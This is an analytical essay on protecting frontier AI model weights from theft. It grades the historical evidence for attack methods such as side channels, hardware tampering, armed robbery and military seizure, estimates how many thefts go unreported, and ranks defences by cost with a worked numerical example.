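Some owners keep their keys in a chip built to resist tampering. An attacker who obtains the chip can dissolve its casing with acid, disturb its power supply until it skips a security check, or fire a laser at single transistors. An attacker can also freeze memory chips so that they keep their contents long enough to be read elsewhere. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory even while they are in use, depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

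RAND's examples are all techniques or demonstrations. Criminals have used similar techniques on easier targets. In the 1990s, for example, pirates extracted keys from satellite television smart cards. They could buy as many cards as they liked and ruin most of them, whereas the chip that protects a frontier model is inside a locked building, and there may be only a few like it.

### Armed robbery and military seizure

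The Chicago data-centre robbery that RAND cites was one of several at a site owned by C I Host, which housed other firms' servers. Goodin (2007), in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*, counts at least four break-ins there in about two years. In 2006 an intruder held a gun to an employee's head, then blindfolded him and tied him up. In October 2007 masked robbers cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw, attacked the night manager with a taser and took at least 20 servers. Thibodeau (2008) reports that they held the manager for two hours.

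The company had advertised fingerprint readers, round-the-clock cameras and double-locking entrances, none of which protected the wall. *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) reports that the company's lawyer thought the robbers probably knew the building and how the company worked. Some former customers said they had lost sensitive data as well as hardware in the break-ins. Nobody has reported that the robbers used the data, and they may only have wanted to sell the machines.

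Soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar on the night of the 2021 coup. Taipei Times reports that at one site they held resisting staff at gunpoint and smashed monitors. The Japan Times (2021) reports that soldiers with rifles and wire cutters ordered technicians to switch off the internet, then cut cables without knowing what they were for. Neither account mentions soldiers copying data. The raids are good evidence that an army can take over data centres in its own country within hours, but not that it can extract data from them.

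Armed forces have captured secrets in other fields. A British boarding party took an Enigma cipher machine and codebooks from a German submarine in 1941, and North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 with several cipher machines aboard. The machines reportedly went to the Soviet Union, which was already buying the matching keys from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist. Having the keys made the machines far more useful, just as having the key to an encrypted weight file would make the file far more useful to a thief.

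An AI company has more reason to fear that a host country's government will seize its machines than that a foreign army will raid an American data centre, because such a raid would start a war.

### Which methods only states can use

RAND's experts disagreed more about physical access, wiretaps and side channels than about ordinary hacking. Their views on supply-chain attacks and human spies also varied widely, but RAND describes side channels as especially contentious. The experts disagreed more about what states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do, probably because states hide their best operations.

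RAND's count of eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible below OC4 doesn't match its own summary, which mentions "about a dozen" that only states can use. The score table in the full study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), contains nine that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. Perhaps the count of eight leaves out military takeover, which is the only one of the nine that the table rates infeasible even for OC4. These five of the nine are physical methods or side channels:

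| Vector | OC1 to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Opening protected hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The other four are deliberate backdoors in access controls, model extraction, planted employees and pressure on an organisation.

A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, so "infeasible" is too strong. If ten gangs each had a 15 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. A score of 3 means a 40 to 60 per cent chance, so the experts expected even the best-resourced states to fail with side channels about half the time.

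Some of these scores also fit the record poorly. Criminals robbed the Chicago data centre and dimmed the cameras at Sumitomo Mitsui, and hacktivists broke into the camera company Verkada and watched live video from inside its customers' buildings. RAND's scores account for whether an attacker would accept the risk and whether the method would bring them closer to the weights, which may explain the low figures. Still, a company that expects no attacks from states has good reason to guard against armed robbery. Attacks that use side channels or target protected hardware are more plausibly limited to states, at least outside the laboratory.

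### Grades

The grade for wiretaps covers secret taps on well-defended links, not court-ordered taps on ordinary phone lines, which are routine. Google counts here as an owner of other valuable data because the NSA was seeking the communications of Google's users.

| Method | Strongest case | What the attacker obtained | Grade | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a building or home | Sumitomo Mitsui, 2004; Russian spies' home, 2005 | Payment logins; copied disks and a password | 3 | Repeated |
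| Planted devices | American typewriters in Moscow, 1976–84 | Text of embassy documents | 3 | Repeated |
| Crossing an air gap by USB | GoldenJackal | Sensitive government information | 3 | Repeated |
| Wiretaps | Google's and Yahoo's private cables, 2013 | Users' data | 3 | Repeated |
| Side channels, for keys and messages | Egyptian embassy in London, 1956 | Cipher settings | 3 | Repeated |
| Side channels or altered hardware, for whole models | Barbaza and colleagues, 2025 | Small models, in a laboratory | 4 | None known |
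| Opening protected hardware | Laboratory work | Keys; pirates did the same to television cards | 4 | None known against guarded chips |
| Armed robbery | C I Host, 2006 and 2007 | Servers, and by some customers' accounts data | 4 | Isolated |
| Military seizure | USS *Pueblo*, 1968 | Cipher machines | 3 | Repeated |

Armed robbery stays at grade 4 because nobody has confirmed that the robbers got any well-defended data. Military seizure ranks higher only because navies have captured secrets at sea, and its grade would be lower if only seizures of data centres counted.

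## How to allow for attacks that never become public

The methods with the least evidence of use, such as side channels and tampered chips, are also among the hardest for a victim to notice. A low grade can therefore mean either that nobody uses a method or that its users haven't been caught. To judge which is more likely, a defender has to estimate the chance that a theft by that method would have become public.

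### How a theft enters the record

A theft enters the record only if someone notices it, investigators understand it, and someone who knows about it tells the public. Different methods tend to drop out at different steps:

| Step | What it requires | Methods that often fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The owner or an outsider sees a sign of copying | Side channels, wiretaps, insiders using their normal access |
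| Understood | Investigators find out how the thief got in and what left | Zero-days in network devices, stolen credentials used long ago, tampered software |
| Disclosed | Someone who knows makes it public | Bribed or coerced staff, extortion that the victim pays, state operations |

Weights are unusually easy to steal unnoticed because copying them leaves the original file in place and working. Serving machines also load the weights whenever they start, so a thief's read looks like ordinary work unless the company records who asked for the file and why.

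Victims often miss ordinary intruders too. In Mandiant's investigations in 2025, victims found the first signs themselves in 52 per cent of cases. An outsider told them in 34 per cent, according to SecurityWeek, and in most of the rest, extortionists probably announced themselves. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when discovered, but for spies and North Korean workers the median was 122 days. These figures exclude intruders who were never found.

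The evidence of an attack may be gone by the time someone notices it. Mandiant describes spies who hid a backdoor called BRICKSTORM in network devices for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. The victims could not work out how the spies had got in or everything they had done. If such an intruder took weights, the case might enter the record at grade 2, as a break-in with no known loss.

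The best measurement of how often victims fail to report attacks comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a criminal gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment. Agents had secret access to the gang's control panel for seven months and could see who its victims were. Only about 20 per cent had reported anything to law enforcement, the FBI's director said in Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023). The victims almost certainly knew they had been attacked. Most were schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations in the United States, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

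Reporting to the police isn't the same as telling the public, so the 20 per cent is only a rough guide. An AI company has even less reason to call the police, since it can keep working after someone copies its weights. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* notes that companies may also pay quietly to avoid bad publicity. The public heard about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year later, and only through a newspaper.

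Under new rules on AI incidents, regulators will learn of more thefts than the public will. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer need not report a theft that causes neither. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. State lawmakers can see the reports, but CalMatters (2025) warns that trade secrets may be blacked out.

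Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must report a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. The office may therefore know of thefts that have not become public.

### RAND's case that the record understates state attacks

RAND argues that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced methods are. It reports that many national security experts said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

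This testimony is plausible but imprecise. RAND interviewed six government specialists in national security, so "many" may mean a handful of people. They were describing attacks they knew of, so somebody had noticed those attacks but nobody had made them public. Many of the targets were presumably governments, which routinely classify such attacks. Companies probably keep secrets less well, because their staff change jobs and talk to journalists.

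RAND also says that most advanced intruders "persist for years before discovery", but the study it cites is about zero-days. That study found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding the same one. A flaw can stay secret for five years even if no intruder stays in any one network for that long.

RAND's historical cases are stronger evidence that secrets can last. The longest-running is Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and its West German counterpart each secretly owned half of it from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 1994. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that these messages made up roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. According to *Operation Rubicon*,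 by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, even the company's employees didn't know who owned it.

The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but the company denied it. The full story came out in February 2020, after reporters obtained a 96-page CIA history, according to the National Security Archive. A cautious grader might have treated the case as disputed for those 25 years, so insisting on confirmation can leave an assessment wrong for a long time.

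The other famous case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages, a and b, that differ in a chosen way. At each stage the cipher mixes in part of a secret key, k, with an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The key cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages:

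(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore predict, without knowing the key, how differences between messages are likely to pass through the cipher. When two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, they provide clues about the key, and enough such pairs reveal it.

Academics published the technique around 1990. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, says that the IBM team that designed the American encryption standard knew about it by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept it secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage. Coppersmith was on the team and admits to strong opinions about the standard, but outsiders can check that the cipher resists the technique well, which fits his account.

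The secret lasted partly because few outsiders were looking. Schneier recalls in *The Legacy of DES* that before DES, all American research on cryptography took place at the NSA. Thousands of academics and companies now work in the field, so a comparable technique would probably surface sooner.

RAND gives two further examples. An export version of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, had a backdoor from 1995 that cut its keys to 32 bits. A computer can try all of the roughly four billion possible keys, yet nobody disclosed the backdoor publicly until 2023. Chinese state hackers used a flaw known as EpMe for at least four years before it was discovered.

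Crypto AG and EpMe were attacks on real targets, while differential cryptanalysis was a hidden ability that nobody is publicly known to have used in those years. All of these cases are unusually striking, so they don't show how long a typical operation stays hidden. But they suggest caution about drawing conclusions from a few years without public reports of an attack. Thieves have had an obvious reason to want frontier language models for only about four years, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

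### What silence is worth

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a lack of public cases should reassure anyone. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that a certain kind of theft has happened. Let d be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. There are two ways to end up with silence:

- no theft happened, with probability 1 − p
- a theft happened and stayed hidden, with probability p(1 − d)

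These add up to 1 − pd. The chance that a theft happened, given the silence, is therefore

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.30 and d = 0.2, this comes to 0.24/0.94, or about 26 per cent, so the silence has barely changed the estimate. With d = 0.9 it comes to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 per cent. The table gives results for other invented starting points:

| Chance before considering the silence | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
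|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

The result is never higher than p, so the absence of public reports is never evidence of a theft, however secretive the attacker, though it can be weak evidence against one. Anyone who thinks hidden theft is likely needs another reason, such as a known motive or the same attacker's success against similar targets.

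The value of d is the product of the chances at each step. If the owner would notice half of all thefts, investigators would understand 80 per cent of those, and half of the understood cases would become public, then d is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. For d to reach 0.9, every step would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

A high d is reasonable if the thief wants attention or money from the victim, or if a stolen model would appear in public, where users could recognise it. d also rises with time, as staff leave, courts open files and spies defect. A low d is reasonable if the thief is a state that wants to use the model quietly, if the theft was recent, or if the company doesn't record who reads the weights. A single d for all thieves would hide the differences between them. The lack of any known extortion over a frontier model's weights is fairly good evidence that none has happened,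 but the lack of a confirmed theft by a state is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen weights.

If there are known cases, d can also help estimate the total. When one theft in five becomes public, two known cases suggest about ten altogether. But this works only for thefts like the known ones. LLaMA and Miqu became public because someone posted the files. Posting files nearly always attracts attention, so multiplying those leaks by five would be a mistake.

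### How threats get exaggerated

Overlooking hidden attacks understates the danger, but public claims can also overstate it. Agencies can gain from alarm as much as security vendors do, since a threat helps them argue for bigger budgets. *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), an interview with a Microsoft researcher, mentions his work on the "shoddy methodology behind cybercrime's scary numbers". Some such numbers come from surveys. If one person in a survey of 1,000 wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss rises by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimated total for a country with 200 million adults.

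RAND's appendix also lists some incidents more than once. It uses the SolarWinds campaign as an example both of forging login tokens and of getting past a second login factor, and Lapsus$ as an example both of tricking staff and of getting past a second factor. Each entry is legitimate, since one campaign can use several methods, but a reader who adds up the examples will count more incidents than there were.

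Reports also conflate exposure to an attack with actual loss. For example, counting every customer that installed the SolarWinds backdoor as a victim would give about 165 times the true number of compromised organisations. The Sumitomo Mitsui case is also easy to overstate, because the hackers' transfers failed.

Suspicions can also be mistaken for confirmed cases. RAND gives eight examples of deliberate backdoors in security systems, but it states only two, Crypto AG and TETRA, as fact. The others are allegations, suspicions or possibilities, except for Curve25519. This is a piece of cryptography that became popular because people feared that the NSA had tampered with the alternatives, and it isn't itself a suspected backdoor.

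The history of the American encryption standard is also a warning. According to Coppersmith, IBM's secrecy about its design reasons hid the cipher's strengths, though many outsiders thought it was meant to hide a trap door.

Secret testimony is even harder to weigh, because outsiders can't check it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies said the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. RAND's rule for accepting unpublished uses requires several experts, which gives some protection, but the experts need not have learned of those uses independently.

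RAND's treatment of the scores has a similar weakness. It ignored expert scores that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group couldn't use a method it had already used. But hardly any evidence could contradict a claim that a method is feasible, so this filter tends to raise the scores.

### Whether unseen attacks can justify any spending

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the sceptic's case most fully. A successful attack can prove that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it's secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. So nobody can disprove a claim that a certain defence is necessary. He reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, which doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

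Herley concludes that defences can only accumulate, because a new or imagined attack can justify adding a defence but "no possible observation argues one out". A company therefore ends up with a long list and no systematic way to rank it. Hidden attacks make this worse, because someone who wants to shield every server room against radio leakage can say that no case is known because the victims never noticed, and could say the same about any other method.

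This is a serious objection to using secrecy as an argument on its own, but it is less damaging to an estimate that someone has to defend with numbers. Under the formula, a lack of public reports is not itself a reason for alarm. Anyone who advocates shielded server rooms therefore has to justify p with evidence about motive, cost and past use, and explain why a thief would choose an attack that shielding would stop. As long as companies leave openings like the known flaws that the Salt Typhoon hackers used, even a state with better tools has little reason to risk exposing them by using them.

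Herley's argument also suggests a partial remedy, which is to give each prediction a time limit, because a prediction that something will happen can't be refuted without one. For example, "spies will steal weights through side channels" could become "by the end of 2029, a court, a victim or a leaked document will confirm that spies have stolen weights through a side channel". If no case is confirmed by then, thefts may still have happened, but whoever made the prediction has to lower p or explain why d is so small.

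The sceptic is still right that p is a judgement. Two careful people could start at 5 and 60 per cent, and if d is 0.2, the absence of public reports would leave them almost as far apart as before.

### Rules for raising and lowering an estimate

The following rules allow for hidden attacks without letting them justify everything:

1. Don't change the evidence grade. It records confirmed cases, so keep any estimate of hidden use separate.
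2. Raise the frequency by at most one step, and only if attackers have used the method on a well-defended target in the last 15 years and victims would usually miss it.
3. If a method has no confirmed use, plan for isolated use at most, only by the best-resourced states (OC5), and only if a state has done something closely similar.
4. Let secret testimony strengthen a case that already has other evidence, but don't rely on it alone.
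5. Give every increase an expiry date, and write down what would reverse it sooner.

The limit of one step is a judgement, but it roughly fits the Hive figure. If victims report one case in five, a method with one known case may have about five, which would make it repeated rather than isolated. Applied to some of the methods in the record, the rules give these results:

| Method | Known frequency | Frequency to plan for | Reason |
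|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Repeated | Routine | Recent use, and many victims can't detect it |
| Wiretaps on private cables | Repeated | Routine, by leading states | A tap needn't touch the owner's computers |
| Side channels, for keys | Repeated | Repeated | Hard to notice, but the confirmed cases are decades old |
| Chips added at the factory | None known | Isolated, by OC5 only | Crypto AG's owners rigged equipment at its maker |
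| Model extraction | None known | None | No similar state operation is known, and the provider can see the queries |
| Armed robbery | Isolated | Isolated | Victims always notice |

An estimate should fall when someone has looked where the attack would have left signs and found none. For example, if the next leaked archive of an agency's own tools covers many years and doesn't mention a method, that is modest evidence that the agency doesn't use it, though agencies keep their best methods in separate compartments. The summaries due from California in 2027 will help less, because California defines an incident narrowly.

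A company can also produce this evidence itself. Suppose it hires a team to stage 20 thefts of a dummy weight file, and its security staff catch 18. Its chance of detecting thefts of that kind is then about 90 per cent. If the company had estimated a 30 per cent chance of such a theft over the next two years, and its alarms detect none in that time, it can lower its estimate that one occurred to about 4 per cent. Because 20 trials are a small sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 68 per cent, which would leave the estimate at 12 per cent. The test also doesn't cover the years before the alarms existed, or thefts by methods the team didn't try.

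## How to rank defences by the evidence, with a worked example

The table below groups the graded methods under RAND's nine categories. Each row gives the best grade and the highest known frequency among the methods in that category. The two may come from different methods.

| RAND's category | Best grade | Highest known frequency | Weaker evidence in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 2 (zero-days) | Routine (known flaws) | Known flaws: 3 |
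| Compromising existing credentials | 2 (stolen or exposed credentials) | Routine | Tricking staff: 3 |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 3 (forged login tokens) | Repeated | – |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 2 (data and servers left open) | Routine | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 2 (flaws in AI software) | Repeated | Model extraction: 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 (USB malware, wiretaps, side channels for keys) | Repeated | Side channels for whole models: 4 |
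| Unauthorised physical access | 3 (entering buildings, planted devices, military seizure) | Repeated | Armed robbery, opening protected hardware: 4 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 2 (all three routes) | Routine (vendors) | Chips added at the factory: 4 |
| Human intelligence | 2 (staff who leave for a rival) | Routine (workers under false names) | Bribed or coerced staff: 3 |

Forged login tokens get grade 3 because Storm-0558 used them to read government mail, and they count as repeated because the SolarWinds hackers forged them too. The grade for flaws in AI software is based on the Ray and Hugging Face cases, which are also evidence for other rows.

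Two grade 1 methods are missing because they don't fit any one category. People with authorised access have repeatedly passed weights on, and an intruder took NovelAI's model from its repositories by an unknown route. A company that sends weights to customers or researchers should treat those copies as a separate path to theft.

The table alone isn't enough to rank defences. Six of the nine categories share grade 2, and the grades don't measure how likely a method is to work against a particular company or how much it would cost to stop.

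### The procedure

1. Choose the attacker to defend against.
2. List the paths by which that attacker could take the weights, and estimate each path's chance of success in a year.
3. Correct the estimates for attacks that never become public.
4. Work out how much each defence would lower the total chance of theft, and divide that by its cost.
5. Buy the best one, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out or nothing left is worth its price.

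The methods that matter depend on which attacker a company is worried about. A start-up worried about criminals can leave out most methods that only states use, but a frontier developer can't. A company worried about both criminals and states should do the calculation once for each, because an average would hide the difference.

A path is a complete route to the weights and out again, so it usually combines several methods. The chance that thieves succeed by a given path in a year depends on the number of serious attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. For example, if a company expects 20 attempts a year and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.996^20, or 7.7 per cent.

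Industry figures help estimate the number of attempts, but they are easy to misread. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of breaches at companies of all kinds involved a third party. That figure covers only breaches that happened, so it isn't the chance that a particular AI company will lose its weights through a supplier. The company's own staged thefts are a better guide to how often an attempt would succeed.

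The correction for hidden use should adjust the number of attempts, because secrecy mainly hides how often attackers try. The limits on such corrections, including the expiry date, still apply.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company estimates its yearly chance of losing its weights at 8 per cent through a break-in over the network, 4 per cent through an insider, 3 per cent through a supplier and 0.5 per cent through physical entry. The weights stay safe only if all four paths fail, so the chance of at least one theft is

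1 − 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.995 = 14.8%

Halving the chance of theft through the break-in path to 4 per cent lowers the total chance to 11.1 per cent, a cut of 3.7 percentage points. Removing the physical path cuts the total by only 0.4 points. The first cut is slightly less than the 4 points taken off the break-in path, because in some years a thief would have succeeded by another path anyway. The benefit of a defence is the number of points it takes off its own path, multiplied by the chance that all the other paths fail.

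The company then considers what each defence costs. One option, a cap on outgoing data, works against three paths because a network intruder, an insider and a compromised supplier all have to move the file out.

| Defence | Effect | Cost per year | Points cut if bought first | Points per $1 million | Points per $1 million after buying the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Halves the first three paths | $3.5 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | – |
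| Faster patching and security keys | Halves break-ins | $2 million | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Fewer people with access | Halves the insider path | $1 million | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Stricter control of suppliers | Halves the supplier path | $1 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Guards and sensors | Removes the physical path | $2 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The cap comes first and lowers the total to 7.8 per cent. The company should then recalculate the value of the remaining defences, as in the last column. Patching is now worth about half as much, because the cap already stops half of the intruders whom patching would have kept out. It still comes second, but its lead over access limits is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates, so the company could reasonably choose either.

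Dividing by cost can mislead when a defence is expensive and can't be bought in part. A company with only $3 million can't afford the cap. Its best choice is to combine patching with access limits, which together cut 5.6 points.

#### If the physical estimate is wrong

If the physical path is really 5 per cent, perhaps because a state has a way in that nobody has noticed, the total is 18.6 per cent. Removing the physical path then cuts 4.3 points and halving break-ins cuts 3.5, so the order of those two defences reverses. Guards and sensors also overtake the cap, cutting 2.1 points per $1 million against 1.9.

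Guards and patching cost the same, and patching ranks first unless the estimate for the physical path reaches about 4.2 per cent, more than eight times the company's figure. If the company believed that only one physical theft in five becomes public and multiplied its estimate by five, it would get 2.5 per cent, and patching would still rank first.

Finding this reversal point is often more useful than refining the estimate. People who can't agree whether the true figure is 0.5 or 2 per cent may still agree that it is below 4.2, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

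### When the paths aren't independent

Multiplying the four chances assumes that success on one path doesn't affect the chance of success on the others. In practice, a determined group may try every path in the same year, and a careless security team may leave several open.

Connections between the paths could lower the total much more than they could raise it. The total can't exceed the sum of the paths' probabilities, 15.5 per cent, which is close to the 14.8 per cent already calculated. It could be as low as 8 per cent if the other paths succeed only in years when a break-in also succeeds.

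As an intermediate case, suppose a capable group targets the company in one year out of five and nobody does in the other four. To keep the same averages, each path must be five times as likely to succeed in that year. The total falls to 12.0 per cent a year. Halving break-ins now cuts the total by 2.7 percentage points and removing the physical path cuts it by 0.2, so both defences help less but their order is the same.

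Overlap between defences can distort the ranking more. The table assumes that patching stops half of the intruders who would have beaten the cap. If both measures mostly stop the same unskilled intruders, the company pays for two defences but gets little more protection than one would give. To detect this, it would have to test them together in a staged theft.

A control that protects against several attack paths should have its own line in the calculation. If one administrator's account can lift the cap, approve a new supplier and open the storage, protecting that account helps defend against all three paths.

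### Ranking by observed use in practice

Organisations already face a similar problem with software flaws. There are far too many to fix at once, and attackers use only a small share of them. The usual severity score, CVSS, rates how much damage a flaw could do on a scale from 0 to 10. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* notes that fixing everything scored 7 or higher can mean fixing more than half of all published flaws.

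Two alternatives rank flaws by their use in attacks. One is CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, started in November 2021. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, requires reliable evidence that an attacker is using a flaw against real organisations before CISA adds it. The other is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day how likely it is that someone will be seen exploiting each flaw in the next 30 days. It is trained on attacks that security companies observe on their customers' networks.

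*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) points out that a list entry records an event while a forecast gives a probability, so multiplying one by the other makes no statistical sense. Evidence grades and estimates of hidden use are also different kinds of evidence that can't sensibly be multiplied, which is a good reason to keep them in separate columns.

#### How well the list works

SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that CISA credits the list with making federal agencies patch much faster. CISA is assessing its own programme, but the claim is plausible because the agencies were required to follow the list.

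The list is short, so following it takes little work but misses most of the flaws attackers use. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found that someone who fixed only the flaws listed as of December 2022 would have fixed 0.5 per cent of all published flaws. Attackers were seen using 53.2 per cent of those listed flaws, but these made up only 5.9 per cent of all the flaws seen in use. A list of exploited flaws probably scored only 53.2 per cent because flaws stay on it permanently, while the study looked for attacks in a limited period.

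The same study also tested the simple rule of fixing the flaws that Metasploit, a widely available attack toolkit, can exploit. This rule did better on both measures, with 60.5 and 14.9 per cent. A published tool shows only that an attack is possible, but in this comparison it was a better guide to which flaws attackers use than the official record of use. This is a reason to take laboratory demonstrations seriously, particularly once someone has turned them into a tool that anyone can run.

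CISA also adds flaws to the list late. Its staff update the list by hand, mostly on American working days, and *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) mentions delays of two or three days for flaws exploited at weekends. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion patching records from Qualys. In 2025 organisations had fixed 12.1 per cent of the affected systems before CISA listed the flaw. Four weeks after listing, 35 per cent were still unpatched, up from 27 per cent the year before. Qualys, which sells patching tools, concludes that companies need more automation, but its figures also show that a good ranking doesn't help much if organisations patch too slowly.

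#### How well the forecast works

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports a fair test of the forecast against the severity score. It reconstructs each system's scores as they stood 30 days after a flaw's publication, takes the top 5 per cent of flaws under each, and counts how many of them CISA added to its list in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both | Expected from random picks |
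|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |

The forecast clearly outperformed CVSS in 2025. The result for early 2026 rests on only 11 flaws, and CVSS would have caught anywhere from one to five of them depending on how the researchers broke ties. Ties were a serious problem for CVSS in both periods. In 2025 it gave so many flaws a score of 9.8 that an arbitrary tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places. When a scale measures only potential damage, too many things score near the top for it to determine which should come first.

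Even in its better period, the forecast missed 24 of the 40 flaws. The test used the fourth version of EPSS. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scores 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast would score 1.

Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, use old forecasts to estimate how much the official lists miss. They combine a flaw's past 30-day forecasts using the same formula as for the four paths above. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, none of the forecasts over 20 periods exceeded 16 per cent, but together they gave a 70 per cent chance that someone had already been seen exploiting it. Several hundred flaws had a combined probability of almost 100 per cent, and many of those weren't on the lists of known exploited flaws that the researchers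 tested.

The forecasts count attempts, including failed ones, so a flaw that attackers constantly try to exploit on patched machines can get a high score without any victims. Mell and Spring also warn that the formula could amplify small errors if the periods aren't independent, and they had no data to measure its accuracy. Still, the formula is one of the few attempts to quantify hidden use.

#### The newer American rule

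In June 2026 CISA began to rely less on the list. CISA (2026) announced a directive that adds three criteria: whether strangers can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. CISA also said that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the American government, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

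CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. These four concern flaws that give an attacker total control:

| Known use | Reachable by strangers | Can be automated | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade |

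So a dangerous, exposed flaw that nobody is known to have used can take priority over one that attackers have used but can't easily reach. But known use shortens the last deadline from the next upgrade, which may be years away, to two weeks.

An owner of model weights can combine use, exposure and impact in the same way, but cannot copy the statistics behind EPSS, which is trained on data from attacks on thousands of software flaws. Fewer than ten cases of lost weights are public, so for now the owner has to estimate the yearly chances of attack from judgement, staged tests and the record of other thefts.

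### RAND's rule for assigning measures

RAND instead assigns each defence to a security level using the feasibility scores for the attack method it is meant to stop. It finds the weakest class of attacker with a score above 1 and puts the defence in the matching level. Side channels score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the first protection against them appears at SL4. Military takeover reaches 2 only for OC5, so defences against it would belong in SL5.

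RAND then adjusted the result with its experts to allow for overlapping measures and the need for several layers of defence. The basic rule does not include cost or how often a method is used, so a method that criminals use every day and one that nobody has ever used end up in the same level if the same class of attacker could carry out both.

This makes sense for RAND's purpose, which is to describe what a system needs to withstand a certain class of attacker. Such a system can't leave a feasible path open just because no thief has used it yet. The rule is less helpful to a company that can't afford a whole level at once. SL3 alone contains dozens of measures, and RAND reports that its experts agreed more on which measures belong in each level than on which contribute most to security.

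RAND recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. At SL2 it also recommends prioritising the most common attacks, such as those through email and weak passwords, so its advice for the lower levels is already close to a ranking by evidence.

### Evidence first or capability first

Ranking by evidence and ranking by capability differ on methods that a serious attacker could use but isn't known to have used. A company that ranks by evidence puts such a method near the bottom until a case appears, while one that ranks by capability defends against it as soon as the attacker it fears could carry it out.

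Ranking defences by evidence directs money to the places where thefts happen, and other people can check the reasoning. It also gives a company a reason to drop a defence, which Herley found missing from most security advice. Its main weakness is that a defence against a new method ranks low until someone has fallen victim to that method. The record also overrepresents careless thieves, who are easier to catch, and it describes a past in which skilled attackers were scarcer, whereas AI agents are now making them more common.

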